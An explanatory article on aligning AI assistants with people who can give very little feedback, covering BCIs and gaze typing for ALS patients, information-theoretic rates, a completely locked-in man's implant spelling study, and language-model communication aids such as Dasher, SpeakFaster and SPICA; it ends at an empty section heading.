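# Aligning AI assistants with people who can give very little feedback

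## How much a person can tell an assistant when every answer is slow

Aligning an AI assistant with a person means getting it to do what that person wants. Developers mostly do this by asking people to rate the assistant's answers, choose the better of two, type a correction, or explain in a sentence what went wrong. Giving this feedback is very hard for some people, though the usual methods assume it is easy. Someone who types by resting their eyes on one letter after another needs about a minute for what a speaker says in two to four seconds. The assistant has to rely on its own assumptions for whatever they don't have time to say.

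### The users and the signals they have left

Much of the research concerns amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles and leaves most people's thinking largely intact. *P300 ERP System Utilizing Wireless Visual Stimulus Presentation Devices* also names brainstem stroke, cerebral palsy and spinal cord injury. A brainstem stroke can take away speech and almost all movement within hours. Severe cerebral palsy, which results from early damage to the developing brain, can make a person's movements too erratic for speech or a keyboard. In ALS the loss comes in stages. Jackson, Azarraga and colleagues (2025), in *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*, say that natural speech is typically lost completely by the third year.

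Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) is the clinical term for methods that replace speech. The simplest need no electronics. A partner holds up a letter board and follows the person's gaze, or asks yes/no questions and watches for a blink. A person can operate a microswitch with one small group of muscles, such as those in the chin or mouth. Typically, a computer highlights options in turn, and the person triggers the switch when the right one lights up.

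People with late-stage ALS can often still move their eyes after losing control of other muscles, so many type by gaze. But they also need their eyes to read the screen, and any glance could register as a click. *iPhoneme* (2026) describes this as the "Midas touch" problem. Gaze keyboards therefore wait for the eye to rest on a key for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, which is tiring and limits typing to roughly 5 to 10 words a minute. Jackson and colleagues report that 72.7% of people who used their eye trackers for less than two hours a day gave tired eyes as a barrier.

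A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands or text, and can work without any muscle movement. Most non-invasive BCIs use electroencephalography (EEG), which records from electrodes on the scalp. In a common design, the P300 speller, the rows and columns of a letter grid flash in random order, and the user's brain produces a recognisable wave about 300 milliseconds after a flash that includes the letter they are attending to. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the low information rate of such systems to the skull, which leaves the signal weak relative to the noise. Electrodes inside the skull pick up much more, but they require surgery, and in early 2025 only people enrolled in clinical trials had them. In a 2011 survey that Jackson and colleagues cite, 84% of people with ALS would have accepted an electrode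 cap, but only 41% would have accepted an operation with a short hospital stay.

### Three uses for the same few bits

A person who can only signal slowly has to divide limited time between saying what to do now ("turn on the air conditioning"), teaching lasting preferences (cooler at night, always), and correcting mistakes. An instruction helps once, while a preference helps every time it applies, if the assistant has generalised it correctly. A correction fixes the current error but may not teach the assistant anything, because the assistant has to work out whether the person disliked the result or had changed their mind.

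*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of someone correcting and rating decoded text at home. It follows a man with ALS and four electrode arrays in his speech motor cortex through more than 3,800 hours of use. After each utterance he could repair the decoded text, and he then picked one of four ratings, from "correct" to "incorrect". He repaired 12.9% of 183,060 sentences and let another 26.1% stand as mostly correct. Only the ratings directly distinguished the sentences he tolerated from the ones the software got right. But for someone who makes one selection a minute, rating a sentence takes as long as adding a letter to the next one.

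An assistant can also learn from implicit feedback, which is anything the user does or shows anyway, such as a deletion, without having to make an extra selection. *Interaction Bandwidths of Non-Invasive BCI for Interactive AI* proposes using consumer EEG this way, as a hint about the wearer's workload and engagement that influences when an AI acts, rather than as a way to give commands.

### Bits, entropy and the worth of one answer

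A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a person may want any of several things, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Eight equally likely requests have an entropy of 3 bits. If one of the eight is almost certain, the entropy is close to zero and the assistant has little left to ask. Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal lowers this entropy, or H(goal) − H(goal | signal). Channel capacity is the most mutual information one use of a noisy signal can carry, given the best choice of how often to send each message.

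Now take a person who answers yes or no through a switch, where the intended answer arrives with probability p and the opposite answer arrives otherwise. The capacity of one answer is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.9, the two terms of H(p) are 0.137 and 0.332, which add up to 0.469. The capacity is about 0.53 bits. So an answer that is right nine times in ten carries only a little more than half of what a perfect answer would. At p = 0.7 the capacity is 0.12 bits, and at p = 0.5 it is zero. (At p = 0.1 it is 0.53 again, because an assistant that knows the switch is usually wrong can reverse the answer.)

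These figures hold for questions where the assistant considers yes and no equally likely. If it is already 90% sure of a yes, the same 90%-reliable answer provides only about 0.21 bits. At one answer every twenty seconds, even balanced questions yield no more than 1.6 bits a minute. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely requests takes 10 bits. Even with ideal coding, which no real conversation achieves, that requires about 19 answers and more than six minutes.

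For interfaces with more than two options, researchers use the information transfer rate. Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, give the standard form. With N options, a probability P of a correct selection and T seconds per selection, each selection carries

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)] bits

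and the rate is 60 × B/T bits a minute. With N = 2 the formula reduces to 1 − H(P). It treats all options as equally likely and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong ones.

That first assumption matters a great deal when the system includes a language model. On a 36-character grid, every correct letter counts for 5.17 bits, even a "u" after a "q". In simulations using EEG from 78 healthy volunteers, Parthasarathy and colleagues raised the transfer rate from about 52 bits a minute with conventional flashing to about 75 with word suggestions from a language model. The brain signals were the same in both cases, so the extra 23 bits came from the prior, which is what the software assumed about the text before the user signalled anything. The transfer rate rose by about 45%, but feedback bandwidth, a stricter measure of how many bits per minute the user's signals carry about what the user wants,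 did not rise by that much.

### Current rates

Ordinary speech runs at over 150 words a minute and some text-based AAC at about 2, according to *It's Complicated* (2026), an analysis of AI-powered AAC interfaces. Able-bodied people using an eye tracker typed 12.6 letters a minute in Meena and Salvi's *Multimodal Appearance-based Gaze-Controlled Virtual Keyboard* (2025). For people who cannot control their gaze, Kojima and Kanoh's *The ASME-speller* (2026) tested an EEG speller that works by ear. Voices speak the letters in three streams of different pitch, one for each row of a keyboard, and the user listens for the wanted letter. Each selection takes about 90 seconds and is correct 76% of the time. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues used an implant to decode attempted finger movements on an imagined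 keyboard.

The table converts everything to words a minute at five characters to a word. The conversions for EEG are approximate.

| Channel | Words a minute | Measured in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | over 150 | general figure | *It's Complicated* |
| Gaze typing, limit set by dwell time | 5–10 | general estimate | *iPhoneme* |
| Gaze typing, new keyboard | 2.5 | 20 able-bodied people | Meena and Salvi |
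| Scalp EEG, visual speller | 2–3 (52–75 bits/min) | simulation from 78 healthy people | Parthasarathy and colleagues |
| Scalp EEG, auditory speller | 0.1 (2.16 bits/min) | 10 healthy people | Kojima and Kanoh |
| Implant, attempted typing | up to 22 | two people with paralysis | Jude and colleagues |
| Implant, attempted speech | 56 on average | one man with ALS, at home | Card and colleagues |

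The figures in the EEG rows come from healthy volunteers, and patients may well be slower. There is decent evidence that patients can be accurate. *Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces based on different paradigms* describes a study in which all 20 participants with ALS copied text with more than 90% of letters correct.

The man in the last row is no longer a low-bandwidth user. At 56 words a minute, he talks with his family, holds a full-time job, and can correct his software more or less as any other user would. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists earlier speech implants that were even faster, at 62 and 78 words a minute, though the 78-word implant had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. Decoding straight to sound is also advancing. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak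 and sing* (2026) reports a synthetic voice with a delay of 10 milliseconds and, on reanalysis, 94% of words intelligible, though experts still want to see that figure in real-time tests.

An implant does not guarantee fast communication. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* describes a person with late-stage ALS who typed about 2 letters a minute 28 weeks after receiving a fully implanted device, and a completely locked-in man with an implant who managed about one. People can also lose other ways to communicate as their disease advances. Jackson and colleagues describe a patient who first used a BCI to supplement other methods, then had only the BCI after losing the ability to use an eye tracker.

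### Why ordinary preference training needs so many answers

Developers usually teach a language model what people like through comparisons, judgements that one of two outputs is better. They fit a reward model, which predicts how a person would rate an output, and then train the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

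P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two outputs. If the scores are equal, the choice is a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better output, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. If either output was equally likely to be the better one, a choice with a gap of 2.2 carries 0.53 bits about which is better, the same as the switch above, while a choice with a gap of 0.5 carries about 0.04 bits. Once an assistant is fairly good, the remaining comparisons are close, and each gives very little information.

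Developers make up for this by pooling comparisons from many raters, commonly tens of thousands or more. One person making a comparison every minute would need about a week without sleep to supply 10,000, not counting the time to read the outputs. Theory gives a minimum number of comparisons needed, but in practice they come from other people, so for a user who answers slowly, the finished reward model is mostly a prior about what people in general like.

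A second problem is that the Bradley-Terry formula attributes all of a person's inconsistency to how close the two scores are, and waiting for more answers would not fix this. If a person's switch misfires one time in ten, their answers will reflect even an overwhelming preference only 90% of the time, and the gap between scores in a reward model fitted to those answers will never exceed 2.2. Unless the developer models the misfires separately, the person's strongest wishes will look like moderate ones.

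### What it means to fail mildly

Each of these users' feedback will sometimes fail, because eyes tire, electrode caps slip and diseases progress. Graceful degradation means that performance declines gradually as feedback becomes scarcer or noisier, and that the decline is visible and can be stopped. Answering three questions shows whether a method has this property.

- **What does the assistant do with no feedback?** This is its default behaviour. It might wait, repeat its question, or act on its prior. Waiting is harmless in a speller and less so in a powered wheelchair that is already moving.
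- **Does performance fall gradually as feedback worsens?** The speller that Parthasarathy and colleagues simulated keeps flashing letters until it is 95% sure of one, so a weaker brain signal at first costs time and not accuracy. Then comes a cliff. When the researchers trained the classifier on other people's EEG, seven of the 78 volunteers ran past the limit of 75 scans and scored a transfer rate of zero.
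- **Can the user or others see the failure and stop it?** A speller that works letter by letter tends to produce visible garble when it goes wrong. A decoder with a language model can produce good English. One sentence that the man in the home study marked as only mostly correct read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A visitor reading the screen might have found it odd, but only he knew which words were wrong, and he needed a working signal to say so.

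## A completely locked-in man who spelled one letter a minute

The man in the home study could still try to speak, and his implant decoded the attempts. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes another man with ALS, who received a similar implant after he became completely locked in, meaning he had lost all reliable control of his muscles, including those of his eyes. He spelled about one letter a minute, and on most of the days he tried, he produced nothing the researchers could read. His case gives an unusually exact measure of how much a person can say at that rate, and his published messages show what he chose to say.

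### From eye movements to a tone

Doctors diagnosed the man, then about 30, with ALS in August 2015, and by the end of the year he could neither walk nor speak. He typed with an eye tracker for a year, until he could no longer hold his gaze on a key. His family then read letters off his eye movements, taking any visible movement as "yes" and none as "no". From March 2018 he used a device that Tonin, Jaramillo-Gonzalez and colleagues built to detect the small voltages that moving eyes produce (*Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients*, 2020). A computer read letters aloud and he chose the ones he wanted, at 0.57 characters a minute. His eye signal kept shrinking, and the device last worked for him in February 2019.

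In both of these codes, stillness meant "no". As his eyes weakened, some of his yeses must have looked like noes, and a listener had no way to tell a real "no" from a failed attempt at "yes".

In March 2019 surgeons placed two arrays of 64 electrodes in his left motor cortex, one in the area for the hand and the other in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. For almost three months the researchers asked him to answer questions by trying to move his eyes, as before, and then by attempting or imagining movements of his hand, tongue or feet, but they found no consistent response. The electrodes were working, because both arrays recorded neurons firing when someone else moved the man's fingers.

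If the team had stopped there, the failure would have seemed to support a hypothesis that Niels Birbaumer, one of its senior members, had helped propose. According to this hypothesis, completely paralysed people gradually stop forming intentions because nothing they intend has an effect.

On day 86 the researchers changed the task. Software counted how often a few chosen neurons had fired over the past second and turned the count into a tone between 120 and 480 hertz, updated four times a second. Faster firing raised the pitch. The man's job was to match a target tone, by whatever means he could find. He shifted the pitch at the first attempt, matched a target on day 98, and was spelling freely from day 106. Birbaumer (2024), in *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, recalls telling him simply to try "thinking". Nobody knows what he actually did in his head. (A press statement, the Wyss Center's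 *Completely locked-in man uses brain-computer interface to communicate*, credits attempted movements, which are what the paper says had failed.)

To answer "yes" he held the tone high, typically for half a second, and to answer "no" he held it low. If he did neither, the software recorded a time-out, so silence no longer counted as a refusal. A synthetic voice offered groups of letters, then the letters within the group he had accepted. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis that Birbaumer co-wrote, adds that he had to repeat every selection to confirm it.

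### The bits in a good day

Each session day began with ten minutes of rest, followed by practice matching target tones. The experimenters usually let him start spelling once he had matched 80% of them. In the practice blocks just before spelling, he got 4,936 of 5,700 trials right, or 86.6%. If both kinds of error are equally common, as they nearly were, the capacity formula for a yes/no switch gives at most about 0.43 bits per answer at that accuracy. The 86.6% somewhat overstates his overall accuracy because it leaves out days when he did too badly to be offered the speller. Accuracy in the worst of the included blocks was still only 50%, which is chance level.

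Chaudhary and colleagues report on 135 session days over about a year. On 28 of them, the man did not reach the threshold for spelling. He used the speller on the other 107 and wrote something intelligible on 44 of those. On those 44 days he averaged 131 characters in 121 minutes of spelling, or 1.08 characters a minute, nearly twice his speed with the eye-movement device. The average information transfer rate in intelligible sessions was 5.2 bits a minute.

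The transfer-rate formula therefore gives about 630 bits for a good day. This is an overestimate, because the formula assumes that he was equally likely to want any of the speller's 30 symbols. If a reader who knows German and the context needs only 1.5 bits to identify each letter, his 131 characters carried about 200 bits.

One public dataset used to train reward models holds 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two chatbot answers. If each vote carries one bit, he would need about 91 good days to cast that many, even at a generous 630 bits a day. At the pace of that first year, casting them all would take two years.

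That covers only the time he would spend answering. He could not see well enough to read, so someone would also have to read both chatbot answers aloud. At two minutes a pair, listening alone would take about 950 two-hour sessions, and a better decoder would not shorten that time.

### What he used his letters for

Silvoni and colleagues list 24 different messages, some of which he spelled on several days. Together they make up less than a quarter of his intelligible output, and the researchers chose which to publish, so sorting them by purpose gives only a rough guide to the proportions.

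| Purpose | Messages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Something now or soon | 12 | a beer (through his feeding tube), an album by the band Tool played loud, a head massage, a film with his son |
| A standing instruction about care | 5 | eye gel more often, head always straight |
| A change to the speller, or a question about it | 4 | turn on word recognition, leave the system on |
| Thanks, praise or affection | 3 | "I love my cool son" |

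One message is hard to classify. He asked for socks but no shirt, and the researchers took him to mean only that night. If he meant every night, the message belongs in the second row.

He used some of his few letters to request changes to the speller that would make later messages easier to write. On day 183 he asked for word recognition, and on day 295 he asked for a way to save, edit and delete whole phrases. However many times he had rated the speller's output, its designers would not have learned from the ratings that he wanted a list of saved phrases.

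His standing instructions also took effort once and then applied many times. On day 254 he spelled "an alle muessen mir viel oefter gel augengel", telling everyone to put gel on his eyes much more often. At his average speed, those 44 characters would have taken about 41 minutes. If his carers applied gel six times a day, the instruction would cover more than 2,000 occasions in a year. To get the same result with ratings, he would have to judge his care again and again, and a bad rating would not show what was wrong. The carer might have forgotten the gel, left his head crooked, or put his hand in the wrong place.

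He also specified when and to whom his instructions applied. "An alle" means "to everyone" and "ab jetzt" means "from now on". "Immer", meaning "always", takes a little under five minutes to spell and turns a request into a rule. On day 461 he added a condition, asking that the head of his bed always go right up when visitors came. A rating doesn't include such words, so a system that learns from ratings has to guess how widely each one applies.

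Spelling takes more answers than this information needs, though. Suppose his carers had a list of 1,000 possible changes to his care, all equally likely. Picking one takes about 10 bits, or 23 answers at 0.43 bits each with ideal coding. The earlier eye-movement system could ask a question every nine seconds, so he would finish in three and a half minutes instead of 41. But this works only if the list contains what he wants, while the speller let him raise a subject that nobody had thought of.

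A standing instruction can also go out of date. Three of the five concern the position of his head. On day 161 he wanted it always straight, on day 251 much higher from then on, and on day 461 fully raised for visitors. His carers may have forgotten the earlier instructions, or he may have changed his mind. His family could ask him. By day 461, an assistant that had stored the rule from day 251 would have been applying it for seven months. Someone who communicates this slowly needs to be able to cancel a stored rule with a single answer instead of spelling for another hour.

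### Running the system and reading the output

The man could not use the system by himself. Experimenters chose which neurons to use and set the thresholds every day, and often again later the same day, because the firing rates drifted. Only one to four of the 128 electrodes controlled the speller at any time. The team visited for three or four days about every two weeks, and in spring 2020 ran the sessions remotely while his wife connected the hardware. The Wyss Center says families could in principle use the system at home. Chaudhary and colleagues are more cautious and say both the software and hardware need changes before a family could manage without technical help. According to Medical Xpress (2022), carers must also learn to check the patient's responses as well as set up the equipment. So on more than 300 days of that year, the people around him had to rely on what he had already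 said or guess.

The man's accuracy on the practice tones only weakly predicted how intelligible his spelling would be afterwards (the correlation was 0.28). Failed sessions were visible because they produced garbled text. Silvoni and colleagues suggest that drowsiness, tiredness or a short attention span caused them, but an observer could not easily have told these apart, or known whether he simply did not feel like spelling. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, point out that complete paralysis of the eyes makes it impossible even to detect whether someone is conscious.

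Three of the paper's authors judged which output was intelligible. They accepted misspelled and incomplete words if the family or an experimenter agreed on the meaning. The published speed and transfer rate come only from sessions that passed this test. These two figures imply about 4.8 bits per character, close to the maximum of 4.9 for 30 symbols, so the calculation seems to have counted nearly every letter as correct. Yet the published messages contain strings such as "immerlqz". Because he was spelling freely, only he knew the intended text, so the error rate depends on what readers think he meant.

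Readers can also tidy a message without noticing. In the 2022 paper, he thanks "niels und seine birbaumer". In the table that Silvoni and colleagues published two years later, the last word is "birbäumchen", his nickname for Birbaumer, which may well be what he intended.

The best evidence that he controlled the speller comes from its first three days, when the researchers asked him to copy his own name, his wife's and his son's, and he spelled all three correctly. Random choices among 30 symbols would produce a given four-letter name once in 810,000 attempts. Chance is no better an explanation for the long German sentences that followed. The researchers later stopped asking for copied words before each session and relied on the tone test, so there is little to show how often the speller picked the wrong letter over the rest of the year. (When a helper takes part in choosing the letters,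 it can be unclear who wrote the message at all, a problem with its own long history.)

It is also slightly uncertain whether he was completely locked in. A later analysis of his eye recordings found small differences between "yes" and "no" when averaging tens of trials. Chaudhary and colleagues reply that these differences were too unreliable to use for communication, but accept that more sensitive measurements might find some remaining control.

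### Consent

According to the paper's methods section, the man agreed to the operation himself, by eye movement, before he lost that ability. His wife and sister then gave written permission, and a family judge visited him and approved. The paper's introduction mentions only his family's written consent, which could suggest that others made the decision for him. The Wyss Center's *A communications platform for people with complete locked-in syndrome* also quotes a researcher who says the man asked to take part.

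A later decision would have had to go through the implant. Poppe and Elger (2023), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases*, discuss whether people in this state should be able to use a brain–computer interface to communicate a choice to die, and argue that having the option might prolong their lives. Repeating the question makes the answer more reliable only under some conditions. If each answer is right 86.6% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers is wrong about 2% of the time. But on a day when his accuracy is 50%, the majority of five answers is no more reliable than a single answer. Birbaumer describes a sensible precaution from his group's yes/no work, which is to repeat a question on different days and also ask its opposite.

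### The retracted paper

Two of the study's researchers had already been in trouble over similar work. In 2017 Chaudhary, Birbaumer and others reported that four completely locked-in patients had answered yes/no questions through a system that used near-infrared light to measure blood flow in the brain through the skull. Spüler, who worked at the same university, disputed the finding in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019). Scientific American reports that he could not reproduce the result from the published data and that an independent expert backed him.

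The German Research Foundation (DFG) found that Birbaumer and Chaudhary had committed scientific misconduct. According to the DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), they had not filmed every examination, though they claimed to have, had analysed individual patients' data only in summary form, and had left out a large amount of data without making this clear. The DFG did not rule on whether the method worked. The journal retracted the paper in December 2019, and its notice, *Retraction* (2019), records that the authors refused to sign and stood by their data and conclusions.

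Birbaumer went to court, and he and the DFG reached a settlement. They agreed that the DFG had followed its own rules and that the sanctions would end on 1 January 2023 (DFG, 2022). The court made no final finding on the misconduct, and the two sides still disagreed about it. Birbaumer told a news site that he had won the case, but the DFG denied that he had won.

The spelling study does not depend on the retracted data. It used a different signal and had co-authors at other institutions. Its firing rates, event logs and software are online, so outsiders can check how well the neurons separated "yes" from "no", though not what the man meant. The earlier findings of selective reporting are a good reason for an independent team to repeat the work with another patient.

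### Later work with people in this state

Nobody seems to have published a second case of a completely locked-in person spelling whole sentences. An earlier paper, *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis*, followed three people with late-stage ALS over 27 months as they answered yes/no questions by attending to flickering lights. One became completely locked in during the study and could still answer. That method needs working eyesight, which the German man was losing.

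The longer and faster records come from people who kept some movement. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* describes a locked-in woman who received an implant in 2015, and *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* reports that she used it independently at home for around seven years. The man in the home study by Card and colleagues could still move his eyes and neck when he enrolled. Silvoni and colleagues argue that such cases cannot settle what happens to thinking after complete paralysis. They also note that the German man had been unable to communicate for only about four months when the tone task first worked, and that he already knew the layout of the speller. Someone who has been unable to communicate for years might do much worse.

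The published record of his spelling ends in June 2020. Birbaumer wrote in 2024 that the man had been able to choose letters ever since the tone task first worked, and that he still answered questions about his quality of life, saying that he liked being alive. If he lost the speller and could only answer yes or no, he could not express a new wish, like the one about the eye gel, until someone asked about it.

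## Language models that turn a few letters into whole sentences

The German man's request for more eye gel was 44 characters long, which would take about 41 minutes at his average speed. A reader could have guessed many of those letters from the ones before them. A language model can make similar guesses because it gives a probability for every possible next letter or word. The user then mainly has to signal what the model predicts wrongly or can't predict. Designers have built communication aids on this idea for more than 25 years. The newer ones need fewer signals from the user, but they also fill in more of the sentence.

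### Dasher and the price of a sentence

*Dasher* (Ward, Blackwell and MacKay, 2000) presents a program for writing by steering instead of pressing keys. A column of boxes at the right of the screen holds the letters of the alphabet. The user points at a box with a mouse or their eyes, and the view zooms in on it. That box contains another column of boxes for the second letter, each of which contains a column for the third, so the user writes a sentence by steering through box after box. Probable letters get bigger boxes, which are easier to hit. After a "q", the box for "u" takes up nearly the whole column.

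The box sizes come from arithmetic coding, a method for compressing text. Picture a line from 0 to 1. Divide it among the possible first letters, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Then divide each stretch among the possible second letters in the same way, and carry on to the end of the text. Every text now has its own stretch, and the length of the stretch is the text's probability, p. To identify the text, a compression program only has to store a number that falls inside the right stretch. Each binary digit of the number halves the part of the line that remains, so narrowing it down to a stretch of length p takes about

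−log₂ p

digits, or bits. Dasher does this in reverse: the user's steering supplies the number, and the program unpacks it into text. Each time the view doubles in magnification, the user has supplied one more bit.

Suppose a text begins with "t" one time in eight, "h" comes next half the time, and "e" follows "th" half the time. Then "the" has a probability of 1/32 and takes 5 bits to specify. The same three letters would take about 14 bits on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space, all equally easy to press.

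Unusual text pays for this discount. All the boxes share one column, so the model can only enlarge some by shrinking others. If each letter of a rare six-letter surname has a probability of one in a hundred, the name costs 40 bits with the model and only 29 without it. In general, if P is how often the user wants each text and Q is the probability the model gives it, the average cost is

H(P) + Σ P log₂(P/Q)

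The first term is the entropy of what the user has to say, which no interface can avoid. The second is the extra information the user must supply when the prior doesn't fit them, and it is zero only when P and Q match. If a model gives half of every column to letters the user never wants, the user must supply one extra bit per letter.

Dasher reduces this penalty by learning as the user writes. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) describes Dasher's prediction method, which resembles a table of the letters that tend to follow other letters and is easy to update. The surname takes less effort each time the user writes it.

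According to *Modelling Noise-Resilient Single-Switch Scanning Systems* (2017), Dasher's language model compresses English to about 2 bits a character. People steering Dasher with their eyes can write 14 words a minute after fairly little practice and up to 25 as experts, compared with 5 to 10 on an ordinary gaze keyboard. Dasher can also work with a single continuous signal, such as breathing. *Efficient Communication by Breathing* reports that an expert can write 15 words a minute with a belt that senses how full their lungs are. At five characters a word and 2 bits a character, that is about 150 bits a minute.

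None of this would have helped the German man, because Dasher generally needs good eyesight. A two-button audio version exists, but as of 2017 nobody had tested it or adapted it for switches that misfire. A better language model could roughly double Dasher's speed, but Dasher has to draw boxes for many possible continuations at once, and a large model may not predict them all quickly enough.

### Typing only the initials

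Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, had the user type an abbreviation and the model write out the sentence. Their system, SpeakFaster, uses two versions of LaMDA, a Google language model with 64 billion parameters, which they trained further on abbreviated dialogue. Someone who wants to say "I saw him play in the bedroom" would use it like this:

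1. They type the first letter of each word, "ishpitb". The model takes these letters and the conversation so far, and offers five full sentences. If the right one is there, the user selects it and the device speaks it.
2. If none is close, they press a "Spell" button, choose one of the initials and start typing that word. Once "bedr" has replaced the final "b", the model offers five new sentences.
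3. If a sentence is nearly right, such as "I saw him play in the backyard", they select the wrong word. The second model then suggests other words beginning with "b" that fit the rest.
4. If that fails too, they type the missing word in full. In the worst case they type every word.

The seven initials carry at most 33 bits, and choosing one of five sentences adds at most 2.3. Writing the same 29-character sentence in Dasher, at 2 bits a character, would take 58 bits. The difference of about 23 bits has to come from a better model and from the earlier conversation.

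Cai and colleagues first simulated a user who never makes a mistake. For this user, SpeakFaster had a keystroke saving rate of 0.657, compared with 0.482 for a conventional phone keyboard with word suggestions. So 100 characters of text took about 34 actions instead of 52, counting clicks on menus and suggestions as well as letters. When the user typed only initials, the model found about two-thirds of the sentences if it had the earlier turns of the dialogue, and about half as many if it didn't.

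When 19 people who do not use AAC tried SpeakFaster on a phone, they made far fewer keystrokes than on the ordinary keyboard, but their overall speed did not change significantly. On average, they were 13% faster when copying a script but 10% slower when making up their own replies. Reading through the suggested sentences took three to six times as long as pressing a key, and working out the initials of a reply while composing it slowed them further.

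For people who type by gaze, each keystroke takes much longer. One man with ALS spent 14.8 seconds a word on keystrokes with his usual keyboard. SpeakFaster added 5.2 seconds a word for reading suggestions, using menus and waiting for the model, but it saved him more time than that on keystrokes. His speed rose from 4.05 to 6.54 words a minute on scripted dialogues, a gain of about 60%. In free conversation it rose from 4.37 to 6.38, but the sample was small and the difference could be due to chance. A second man with ALS went from 8.1 to 10.4 words a minute, a gain of 29%.

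The slower a person's signal is, the longer they can spend checking suggestions and still save time. A synthetic voice could have read five seven-word sentences to the German man in about 15 seconds, while he needed almost a minute for one letter. He would still have had to pick one of the five with yes/no answers that were wrong about one time in seven.

The two men's gains may not carry over to everyday conversation. In the unscripted tests, participants had to keep each reply under ten words and leave out personal information, including the names, places and medical details that a general model predicts worst. The word-replacement model also helped the first man less when he was speaking for himself, offering the word he chose 58% of the time in scripted dialogues but 21% of the time in unscripted ones. The second man's baseline speed came from 856 real utterances over six months, while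 his SpeakFaster speed came from 27 phrases in test conversations with an experimenter, so the two speeds aren't directly comparable. Both men's keystroke saving rates, 0.36 and 0.32, were about half of what the simulation predicted, mostly because of typing and selection errors.

### Guessing from the surroundings

The same initials can stand for very different sentences. Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026), in *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, give the example "hwtgoap", which could be "he wanted to go out and play" or "how we think governs our actual perception". They measured how much the suggestions of a model, Gemini-3-Pro, improved when they added the speaker's purpose and emotion, how explicitly the speaker was talking, which objects were in view, and what the scene looked like. With all of this context, one of the model's five suggestions had the right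 meaning up to 88% of the time, about twice the rate for initials alone.

The researchers also compared describing the context in the prompt with activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity directly. To steer a smaller open model, they ran it with and without the context, took the difference between the two patterns of activity, and added that difference to the model's activity while it wrote from the initials alone. For purpose and emotion, steering the early layers worked about as well as a description. For objects, a description worked better than steering the early layers, though steering the later layers also did well.

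This was a simulation without AAC users, and another language model judged whether the meanings matched. The 88% was measured on sentences that a language model had written to fit particular purposes and emotions, which the researchers then supplied as context. A real device would have to estimate the user's mood from a camera, a microphone or past messages. If it wrongly inferred that the user was angry, all five suggestions might be angry, and the user would have to spell out a calm sentence. The success rate was 73% on a harder test, which used opening lines that people had written about photographs.

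### Two bits for a whole reply

Some designs don't require even the initials. *SPICA* (Murali, 2026) describes a system that transcribes what the other person says, searches the user's stored journals, messages and personal details, and offers three complete replies, plus a fourth option for asking the other person to clarify.

A choice among four replies carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits if all four are equally likely and less otherwise, whether the replies are one word or a paragraph long. If the user picks the first reply 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, a choice carries 1.36 bits on average. Utterances in the simulated conversations used to test SPICA averaged 13.6 words, which would take about 136 bits to write in Dasher. The user therefore supplies less than 2% of that, and the model supplies the rest. Over a conversation with 20 replies, the user contributes at most 40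 bits, enough to write about 20 characters in Dasher.

Two bits are enough if one of the three replies is what the user would have said anyway. But the choice only shows that the user preferred that reply to the others on the screen, and SPICA learns from it as if it showed more. When the user picks a reply, SPICA increases the weights of the stored memories that went into it and reduces all other memories' weights by a fixed fraction. If that fraction were 5%, a memory that was never used would lose almost two-thirds of its weight over 20 replies. A subject that SPICA rarely offers early on therefore becomes less likely to appear later, even if the user would have liked to discuss it. Murali notes that people may accept an imperfect reply because correcting it takes too much effort, and SPICA would record that as approval.

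The live test involved one man with severe cerebral palsy-like paralysis of all four limbs, who communicates at 7 to 10 words a minute with a switch. Two AAC experts gave the replies 4.4 and 4.5 out of 5 for authenticity, and his conversation partner gave them 3.6. The man himself, who could best judge whether the replies sounded like him, could only answer yes or no when asked if he was satisfied. Some replies contained swearing or stiff formality that did not match his usual style. Repeatedly choosing between options became tiring over longer sessions.

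KWickChat, an earlier system, needs a little more input. The user enters a few keywords and the model writes a sentence around them. *Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports that this saves about 71% of keystrokes. Keywords let the user set the topic, but they can leave the message ambiguous. For example, "doctor" and "tomorrow" could fit a request for an appointment or a refusal to go to one.

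### How much control users gave up

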